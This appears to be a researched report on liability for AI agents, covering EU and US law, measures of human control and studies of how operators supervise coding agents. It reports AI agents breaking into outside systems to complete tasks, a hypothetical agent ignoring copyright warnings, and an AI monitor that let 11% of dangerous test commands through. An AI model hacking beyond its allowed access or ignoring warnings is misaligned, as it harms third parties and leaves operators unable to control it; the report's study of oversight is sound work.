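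If the hotel owner sued in California, the travel agent's operator could not argue that the software acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a loop of this kind, or that the product maker was mostly at fault. The first of these arguments is close to the banned one, since the software's autonomy may be why nobody foresaw the loop. Courts will have to decide which arguments the ban covers.

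The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.

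Control still matters under the directive, because it determines how long a manufacturer is liable for new defects. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from something still within the "manufacturer's control", such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, whether or not the manufacturer uses it.

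Suppose a family buys an AI agent in 2027 to run their heating. In 2029 an update makes it misread the temperature, and it turns the heating off during a frost. A grandfather falls ill and the pipes burst. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent worked perfectly in 2027. The manufacturer would have a much better defence if it had sent out a fix that the family never installed. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

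The directive would not help the hotel owner. It covers individuals' claims for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they never use professionally. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as lost bookings or the price of a ticket for the wrong day, so many of the mistakes that office agents make will fall outside it.

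### Hacking law and two American bills

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks have both argued that existing liability law would work better. But Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) describes the liability gaps as especially serious for model developers.

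Liability is most uncertain for hacking, because the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), generally requires intentional access. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. The law is less clear when a company gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent breaks in to complete it.

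One clause of the statute covers people who cause damage recklessly. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, suggests a prosecutor might argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off, telling it to exploit software flaws and giving it some internet access could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. However, the clause still requires the person to have accessed the computer intentionally, even if they caused the damage recklessly. According to the firm, no court has yet said how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

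Weil thinks an agent could therefore do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being legally responsible (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). This claim is more convincing for hacking law than for the law as a whole. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could support civil cases (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

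Control may also determine who "accesses" a computer. Amazon brought a hacking claim against Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that can use Amazon's website for a customer. The law firm Shumaker explains that the Ninth Circuit examined how the user, the browser on the user's machine and the two companies' servers were connected. The judges left open whether different evidence could show that Perplexity had enough control over the assistant to count as accessing Amazon's servers itself. They also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law.

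Two proposals in Congress would change these rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the act would amend the CFAA to set separate tests for operators and developers. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

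| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hacking by AI agents | Harm that AI agents cause to third parties |
| When operators are liable | They knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss | The draft concentrates on developers |
| When developers are liable | They knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and did not take reasonable precautions | Even if they took reasonable care |
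| Consequences | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Civil liability |
| Public launch | 1 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

Suppose an AI travel agent breaks into an airline's database to find unpublished fares, and the airline spends $200,000 repairing the damage. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the operator would probably not be liable if it had no idea that the agent would do this. The developer would be liable if it should have known that its agent could hack and had not restricted it properly. If the developer had taken reasonable precautions and they failed, the airline might recover nothing from either company. If Trahan's draft covered this kind of loss, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable precautions.

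The Hawley–Murphy bill closes much of the gap around intent but keeps fault as the basis of liability. Accounts of its test for developer liability differ. Before the bill's launch, Roll Call reported that it would punish "reckless design", but 葉 and Stanciuc both describe a duty to take reasonable precautions, which is much easier to breach.

Neither proposal is law, and sources differ on whether the Senate bill has been introduced. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, described the bill as "announced." Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the same day that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it.

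Ohm offered the senators a compromise between fault and strict liability. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious physical injury. For other losses, he suggested letting people sue under the CFAA over an agent's attack. Strict liability would apply if an agent disabled a hospital's equipment and seriously injured patients, but not if it only emptied a hotel.

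### Deterrence and insurance

Companies that must pay for all the harm they cause may abandon useful products. For example, an agent might produce $100 million in benefits a year and cause $30 million in harm, while its developer earns only $20 million because most of the benefits go to people who never pay for it. Society would gain $70 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $10 million and withdraw the agent. Herbosch calls this problem benefit externalisation and says it is one of the few areas where AI may need special treatment.

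A negligence rule can lead to the opposite mistake. If the same agent caused $150 million in harm despite reasonable care, its developer would owe nothing and would keep selling it, even though society would be better off without it. Strict liability is therefore more attractive for agents whose benefits go mostly to paying customers, since the developer can add the cost of accidents to the price.

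A rule that is stricter for software than for people can also discourage companies from adopting safer technology. Suppose a company's human drivers injure ten pedestrians a year, six of them through negligence, and delivery robots would injure seven. The company pays for six injuries if it keeps the drivers, but for all seven if it switches to robots and is strictly liable for them. Huberman's proposal reduces this problem because a court would judge a robot's conduct much as it judges a driver's.

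Insurance can spread the cost of accidents, but only if they do not all happen at once. In the hotel example, $400,000 a year was enough to cover about ten separate losses. If one faulty update made all 10,000 agents get stuck on the same weekend, the losses would total $400 million, or a thousand years of premiums. Insurers worry about this because so many agents run on the same few models. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies.

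Strict liability is still possible. Nuclear accidents are also rare and potentially enormous, and many countries handle them by combining strict liability with compulsory insurance and a cap on what the operator must pay. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves victims or taxpayers to cover the remaining losses and weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. A cap would therefore undermine Weil's plan, which mainly aims to make developers take those accidents seriously.

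Insurers would probably also consider control when setting premiums, even if liability did not depend on it. An insurer has good reason to charge less if an agent can buy only refundable tickets or has to stop after five failed bookings. Operators with weaker control would then pay higher premiums, without a court having to measure that control.

### Dividing the bill

A strict rule spares the victim from proving who controlled the agent, but the companies may still dispute this among themselves. Under the EU directive, if several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. National law then determines how the company that paid can recover money from the others. Judges who divide the cost are likely to consider what each company did and could have prevented, and so to apply much of the control test.

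The argument is less harmful there because the companies have better access to the records than the victim does, and she has already received her money. They can also settle the matter beforehand by contract. But a large developer could use such contracts to push the whole cost onto small customers. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would prevent this by cancelling any contract that makes someone else cover a frontier developer's liability. The EU directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to recover money from that company.

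Legislators can avoid most of the argument by naming one party to pay. International nuclear treaties make the operator of a plant liable to victims even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The proposed AI LEAD Act in the United States would treat developers similarly. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer was available and solvent. Deployers could still be liable for misusing a system or changing it without authorisation.

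Those exceptions depend on what the deployer did with the agent. If the hotel owner sued under such a law, the developer would probably try to show that the travel company had changed the agent's settings without permission, and the court would again have to examine what each company controlled.

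## Whether control can be expressed as a number

Dividing damages among operators according to their control, as the European Parliament's 2020 draft proposed, would be easier if courts could measure control. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas that might help, although nobody designed them for this purpose. They measure different things and can give the same person very different scores.

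### Whether a choice made a difference

Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had acted differently. This test gives an odd answer when several people each contributed more than enough. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single vote mattered, so nobody seems to have caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by measuring how close each person came to making the difference. Their "degree of responsibility" is:

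**1 / (N + 1)**

A person scores 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's choice. In a 6–5 vote, the result depends on each of the six winning votes, so N is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so N is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. Anyone whose choice did not cause the outcome scores 0.

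Suppose a company's AI agent pays an invoice if either of two managers approves it, and both approve a fraudulent one. Each manager scores 1/2. If the company had required both approvals, each would score 1. The scores total 1 under the first rule and 2 under the second, so a court could not read them as shares of the loss. When one approval is enough, each manager's score also falls as more managers approve. If ten managers approved the payment, each would score only 1/10.

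The formula ignores what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and kill him. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could also calculate blame from what a person should have known.

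In the flight example, suppose the travel coordinator approves a $600 ticket for the wrong day on a screen that shows only the price. She could have stopped the purchase, so her degree of responsibility is 1. If she reasonably believed that the agent got one date in 1,000 wrong, her degree of blame is 0.001. If her employer had told her that the agent got one date in 20 wrong, her degree of blame would be 0.05.

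Both scores depend on how someone models the event. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it otherwise. They give Suzy a score of 1/2 and Billy 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that Suzy's score depends on which alternative situations the model allows. In a lawsuit over an AI agent, each side would have a reason to choose a model that lowered its own score. Chockler and Halpern also leave out what people intended and what else those people could have done, and acknowledge that moral judgements seem to need both.

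### How much someone could have changed

A supervisor may have a great deal of power over an agent and never use it. "Empowerment", a measure from robotics and artificial life research, is meant for this kind of unused power. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it using channel capacity, the engineering term for the most information that a communication channel can carry. Here the channel runs from a party's actions to what happens later:

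**Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S)**

A is the party's action and S is the later state of the world. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions.

A supervisor who can reliably approve or reject a purchase has 1 bit of empowerment. If she can choose among four settings with four different results, she has 2 bits. A disconnected stop button gives her 0 bits. If the agent works so fast that her stop button takes effect in time on only half of her attempts, the button gives her about 0.32 bits.

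These empowerment scores stay the same even if the operator never touches the controls. As *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains, the formula uses a party's potential actions, not its actual ones. That makes empowerment the closest of these measures to the right to control in employment law.

Empowerment counts useless options, which is a serious weakness. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare two ways a robot could respond to a person who has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. In the first, she can flip seven switches unrelated to any of her goals, which gives her 9 bits of empowerment but no way to reach a goal. In the second, she can reach whichever goal she has, but her empowerment is only about 3.7 bits.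 Similarly, a shopping agent with hundreds of colour schemes could give customers high empowerment even if they had no way to cancel an order.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider how much influence a person's behaviour actually generates, how much the results reveal about her goal, and how likely she is to reach it. They conclude that none of these quantities is the amount of control she exerted. In 1,000 simulated environments, empowerment and the measure of how much results reveal about goals gave the same best situation for the person only 57.8% of the time.

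They do offer a statistic that a company could calculate from its logs. It compares p, how often people get what they wanted, with q, how often they would get it by chance:

**p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))**

Say customers ask an AI travel agent for one of four destinations equally often, and it books the right one 90% of the time. The minimum information the bookings must reveal about what customers wanted is then about 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If the agent were right only 25% of the time, as it would be by chance, this minimum would be 0. But if it never booked the right destination, the minimum would be about 0.42 bits, because consistently avoiding a customer's choice still reveals something about that choice. The company therefore has to look at the success rate as well as the minimum.

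Researchers have begun to estimate influence from text logs. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained a system to estimate how much knowing an AI agent's action helps to predict what the agent will observe later. They tested it on text versions of a grid-navigation game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true value directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings.

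However, Song and colleagues measured the influence of the AI agent, not of its operator. They also measured how the agent actually behaved, without searching for the maximum in the original definition. To study an operator in the same way, researchers would need records of the operator's approvals, interruptions and changes to settings, and of what happened afterwards.

### How much a human reviewer adds

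Many companies have an AI agent recommend an action and a person make the final decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a formula for the person's share of causal responsibility in such systems. They define it as:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is the final outcome, and H(Z) is its entropy, which measures its uncertainty in bits. Y stands for everything on the machine's side: the information it collected, its analysis and its choice of action. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. Douer and Meyer attribute this remainder to the human.

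If a reviewer always has the last word, the outcome is her decision, X. The formula then becomes (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X), where H(X, Y) is the combined entropy of her decision and the machine's recommendation, Y. Two later papers on the model misprint H(Y) as H(X).

Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payment reminders. It recommends "send" for half of them and "hold" for the other half, and a reviewer reverses 5% of its recommendations at random.

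1. Half the reminders still go out, so the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit.
2. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer followed it and a 5% chance that she reversed it.
3. The remaining entropy is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
4. Her share is 0.29 divided by 1, which is about 0.29.

If she reverses only 1% of the recommendations, her share falls to about 0.08. If she approves everything, it is 0.

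A reviewer who ignores the agent and flips a coin scores 1, because her decision cannot be predicted from the agent's recommendation. The measure therefore counts random decisions as contribution. It also cannot distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. Someone who reads every reminder carefully and reverses exactly the 5% that are wrong scores the same 0.29 as someone who reverses 5% at random, provided that the errors are equally common among both recommendations. A reviewer who checks every reminder and finds that the agent is always right scores 0.

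The score also depends on how varied the agent's recommendations are. If the agent recommends "send" 95% of the time and the reviewer still reverses a random 5%, her score rises from 0.29 to 0.63. Her behaviour has not changed, but the outcome is more predictable, so her reversals account for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. If she blocks every reminder, she decides every outcome, yet her score is undefined because the formula divides 0 by 0.

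Douer and Meyer designed the calculation for a rational reviewer who knows how reliable the machine is. She would not decide by flipping a coin, and she would reverse the machine's decisions based on information it lacked. This assumption is reasonable for comparing designs before a company builds a system, but a court has to deal with how people actually behaved.

They had considered the 1/(N + 1) formula and found it unsuitable because it applies to a known event with a known set of actions, whereas designers need to predict a person's average contribution over many uncertain events. They applied their own formula to weapons that identify targets automatically and found that the human share was often low even when people had major roles. They concluded that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" are misleading.

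### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 60 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a series of rectangles and judged whether each came from a group of intact items or a group of defective ones, which were taller on average. The groups' heights overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed a computer system's classification of each item.

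The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by increasing the overlap. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87%. They judged 100 items with each, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. Afterwards they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | System's ability | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
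|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculated share is what a rational student would have contributed, and the measured share comes from what the students did. The two were fairly close except when weaker students used the better system. Those students trusted their own judgement too much when they should have followed the light almost every time. Their extra "responsibility" made the results worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light.

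The students' feelings of responsibility followed the same pattern as their measured contributions, but were influenced more by their opinion of the system than by their actual contribution.

A difference in goals can also change the calculated share. A weaker student's share should rise from 12% to 73% if an accurate system is tuned to raise far more false alarms than the student would want, because following it blindly no longer makes sense. Douer and Meyer tested this prediction with another 30 students. They report that the model's predictions correlated strongly with both measured and felt responsibility across the two experiments.

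These were simple tasks with immediate feedback. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work may have to judge a long chain of actions and may not learn of a mistake for weeks.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors there alert a control-room worker when a milk container is empty, and the worker starts a cleaning cycle. If the alert is false, the cycle pumps detergent into the milk. But the alerts are right 99.975% of the time, while workers estimated that they could judge correctly whether a container was empty about 90% of the time on their own.

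Even when the worker suspects a false alert, the container is empty about 99.8% of the time. Checking first costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right, while cleaning straight away loses only about 11 shekels of milk and detergent on average. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, so the worker's calculated responsibility is 0.

The researchers asked five people at the factory about a worker who obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. One of them, a control-room worker, thought the colleague had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker took a similar view. In another scenario, the worker doubted a correct alert and went to check, which cost 750 shekels. Three of the five held the worker responsible for that loss too.

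Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal, but the answers still illustrate how someone can become a moral crumple zone by following a system that is usually right. In the first scenario, the shift supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the managers thought the worker should have called to ask. They had a point that the formula misses, because an average of 0 over thousands of alerts doesn't show whether someone should have questioned this one.

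### Judging a single decision

The average measure relies on entropy, which describes many events, so it cannot be calculated for a single event. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two measures for a single past decision.

One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the situation: one from the machine's information alone, one from the person's own information and one that combines them correctly. The human share is:

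**D(combined, machine) / [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, human)]**

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the combined estimate is the same as the machine's, the human share is 0.

The other measure is how reasonable the chosen action was. It is e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected value of an action given everything the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and much worse ones score close to 0.

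The numbers in their worked example would fit a bank employee who checks payments, one in five of which is fraudulent. The computer flags a payment, and on that evidence alone the chance of fraud is 72%. The employee's own evidence alone would put the chance at 1%. Taken together, the evidence puts it at 8%. She lets the payment through, and it turns out to be fraudulent.

The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so she supplied about 79% of the information. The expected value was 7.6 points for letting the payment through and −8.4 for blocking it. Her decision therefore scores 1 for reasonableness, despite the loss. She had most of the responsibility for the assessment but did nothing careless.

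This approach is closer to negligence law than an average is, because it judges a decision by the information available at the time. But the information measure assumes that the operator combined the evidence correctly, which an investigator usually cannot observe. The reasonableness score also depends on the units. If an option is worth $1 less than the best one, it scores about 0.37 when the calculation is in dollars and almost 0 when it is in cents. A court would have to choose a scale before it could interpret the score.

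### How much of a text came from a person

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, apply information theory to text that an AI system writes from a person's prompt. Their score is:

**I(x; y) / I(y)**

Here x is the prompt and y is the finished text. I(y) measures how unlikely the text is under a language model that has not been given the prompt. I(x; y) is how much that measure falls when the model is given the prompt. If it falls from 100 units to 40, the human contribution is 60/100, or 0.6. Calculating the score requires the prompt, the text and the probability that the model assigns to each piece of the text.

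To test the score, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 examples each of news articles, poems, patent abstracts and scientific abstracts. They had AI models polish the complete text or write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, just a subject. As expected, scores fell as the prompts gave less information. The score also agreed with human judgements on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs. But they used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so this result is weak evidence of how well the score handles close cases.

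Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, found a simple way to inflate the score. They asked AI models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". A code like this is almost impossible to predict without the prompt and easy to predict with it, so it is scored as a large human contribution even though it adds nothing to the news.

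With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt, but 15% when it saw the request without the codes. A company with complete records and an outside auditor with partial ones could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

In another test, Amin and colleagues added codes to finished articles and varied only whether the prompt showed those codes to the evaluator. Across seven models and 300 news items, showing the codes raised the score in all 2,100 cases, by an average of 32 to 51 percentage points depending on the model.

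The score gives more weight to surprising passages, whatever they mean. Suppose the body of an article has 400 units of surprise and a score of 0.40, and a line of codes has 100 units and a score of 0.95. The whole text then scores 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so one meaningless line has raised the score by 0.11.

A prompt does not show who wrote it, and better scoring would not solve this problem. A person may have developed the ideas in it or pasted them from another AI model. If both cases could produce the same transcript, a method that uses only the transcript must give them the same score, so in at least one case it will be wrong by at least half of the disputed contribution. Amin and colleagues recommend relying on evidence of how someone produced the text, such as authenticated interaction logs and revision histories. The same problem arises when an instruction appears under an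 operator's account, since another AI agent may have written it.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, object to the score's starting point because even a user who contributes nothing else has to tell the model what the task is. They instead compare a text with what a model would write from the task description alone. Their method extracts the ideas from the text, removes a few at a time and has a model rebuild the text from the rest. The more ideas the method has to remove before the rebuilt text looks ordinary, the higher the text scores.

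This would give credit to a scientist who finds four errors in a paper and has an AI model write them up as a review, even though the model chose most of the words. It also does not score the original wording. But Sharma and colleagues examine only the finished text, so they cannot tell whether an unusual idea came from its supposed author or somebody else.

According to Amin and colleagues, the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that merely providing prompts does not give someone enough control to be an author. A detailed prompt could therefore receive a high control score without making its writer the author of the result. Authorship also differs from liability, since someone who tells an agent to send a defamatory letter may have caused the harm without writing any of it.

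### Matching measures to legal questions

Suppose the reviewer of payment reminders has a working veto but has never used it. The agent recommends sending a threatening letter to someone who owes nothing, and she approves it. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because she could have stopped the letter. Her average share under the ResQu model is 0, because she always follows the recommendation. Her degree of responsibility for this letter is 1, because it would not have gone out without her approval. All three scores are correct, but each is relevant to a different legal question.

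| Measure | What it captures | Closest legal question | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Power held | Did this party have the right to control the agent? | Dated permissions and settings, and tests of whether each control works in time |
| ResQu average | Power used over many decisions | Did anyone regularly exercise control? | Each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the final action |
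| ResQu measures for one event | Information used and quality of the choice | Was the person careless? | What the person saw, the machine's error rates and the cost of each kind of mistake |
| Degree of responsibility | Difference made to one event | Did this party's choice cause the harm? | Who could approve or block the action, and what would have happened otherwise |
| Xie score | How far a prompt predicts a text | None directly | The complete prompt, evidence of who wrote it and the model's probabilities |

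The ResQu average fits only part of the legal idea of exercised control. It cannot satisfy a rule like the "effective control" test for states, which requires proof that someone directed a particular operation. A court would need the records of that operation.

Ordinary chat logs rarely contain enough information to calculate the ResQu average. An operator has to save the agent's recommendation before the reviewer changes it, the reviewer's decision, and what the agent then did. The compliance logs for OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent would have left out much of this. Permission records also need dates, because an operator may tighten the agent's permissions after an accident.

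The ResQu model assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, so if a developer updates the agent, the operator should calculate separate scores for the periods before and after the update. Small samples also make the score unreliable. A reviewer who reverses 1% of recommendations on average might reverse none in one batch of 200 and five in another. Her score would be 0 for the first batch and about 0.17 for the second.

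### Tracing fault without a formula

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a graph that a court could use instead. Each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows show how one influenced another. Each arrow has a label, such as "prompt" or "design choice", and a heavy, moderate or light weight. AI agents appear on the graph but cannot be liable, so a court would follow the arrows back to people and companies.

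An arrow is heavier if the action pushed the agent towards a harmful goal, if the harm was foreseeable and if the action fell below a reasonable standard of safety. These three factors determine its weight and stand in for the legal ideas of intent, foresight and care.

In their example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer's documents show that it trained CreatorBot mainly to "maximize data acquisition and synthesis speed" and gave legal compliance a lower priority. The developer's tests had found that the system tended to copy protected material, and CreatorBot's logs contain warnings of probable infringement that it then ignored. The only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a better filter was available.

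On these facts, the arrow from the developer to CreatorBot would be heavy. The user asked only for a lawful report, so the arrow from the user should be much lighter.

This proposal is more optimistic than Mukherjee and Chang's earlier work, in which they doubted that courts could separate human contributions from those of machines. The graph does not require an exact separation because it is based on what each company decided and what it knew. Lawyers can find this out from design documents, test reports and logs.

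The weights are still a matter of judgement. Mukherjee and Chang say that a court could use a scale from 1 to 5 instead of words, but the numbers would only record the judge's opinion. Juries already assign percentages of fault without a formula. But the graph shows the reasons for each weight, so the losing side can challenge a particular arrow.

### What the measures mean for the three views

The view that responsibility should follow control requires more than these measures can provide. They can identify extreme cases, such as a supervisor whose stop button was disconnected. But a judge could not use them to find that an operator had 30% of the control and a developer 70%, because the measures use different scales and the scores for different parties need not add up to 1.

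The ResQu model also divides responsibility between people and machines, not between companies. If an employer removes its only human reviewer, the human share drops to 0, but the employer still chose the agent, set its permissions and decided to run it without review. A court that treated the ResQu score as the employer's share of liability would excuse the employer because it had removed the reviewer. Supporters of the control view would do better to use a graph, which can include those earlier choices.

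These difficulties give some support to the view that liability should not depend on control. Even if the hotel owner whose rooms an AI agent kept reserving obtained the logs, she would still have to persuade a court to accept one measure of control over another.

The evidence is most useful to people who think no one should be blamed without having had meaningful control. A low ResQu score over thousands of decisions is good evidence that a reviewer had little effect, whatever her job title. The experiment with students also showed that a person can increase her share and make the results worse.

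However, a high score does not show that control was meaningful. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, but not that causal responsibility is enough. The reviewer who flips a coin has the maximum score, but her decisions do not respond to any reason for sending or holding a letter, so the system would fail the tracking condition. An investigator has to look at why she reversed particular recommendations, as well as how often, to detect this failure.

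## Whether operators lose control as agents act for longer

Operators set an agent's goal and permissions before it starts, so a longer run doesn't necessarily weaken their control over either. It is more likely to weaken their ability to see and understand what the agent is doing and to stop it in time, because they have to do these things during the run. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because software developers were the first to use agents heavily.

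### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A "turn" starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, though it later fell somewhat.

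The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users may have come to trust the agent with more ambitious work.

People also run several agents at once. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the top 1% of users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of six agents working for ten hours without a break. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a blog summary of OpenAI's usage data, reports that 28.6% of OpenAI staff regularly oversaw five or more agents. Outside the company, about 64% of individual users never ran two at the same time.

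### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

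This could mean that experienced users have less control. Someone who approves each command decides before it runs, but someone who relies on interrupting has to be watching, and a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it. Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

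Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

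Counting interruptions cannot settle whether operators lose control as agents act for longer, because the counts don't show whether the user stepped in before or after any harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

*SWE-chat* (2026) is an outside check based on coding sessions that developers agreed to make public. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. They objected much more often after the agent had finished. About 46% of their prompts led to a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users in these sessions interrupted it more often than it asked them questions, the reverse of what Anthropic had found.

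These developers still directed the work, mostly after each turn. That is a reasonable way to control an agent that writes code, which they can test and discard, but it would work less well for one that sends emails or pays suppliers.

### What approval was worth

An operator loses little control by giving up approval if approval was catching few mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a coding test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

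Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not risking their own code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant requests for approval do not make people safe. But he points out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's claims about how well auto mode resists attacks.

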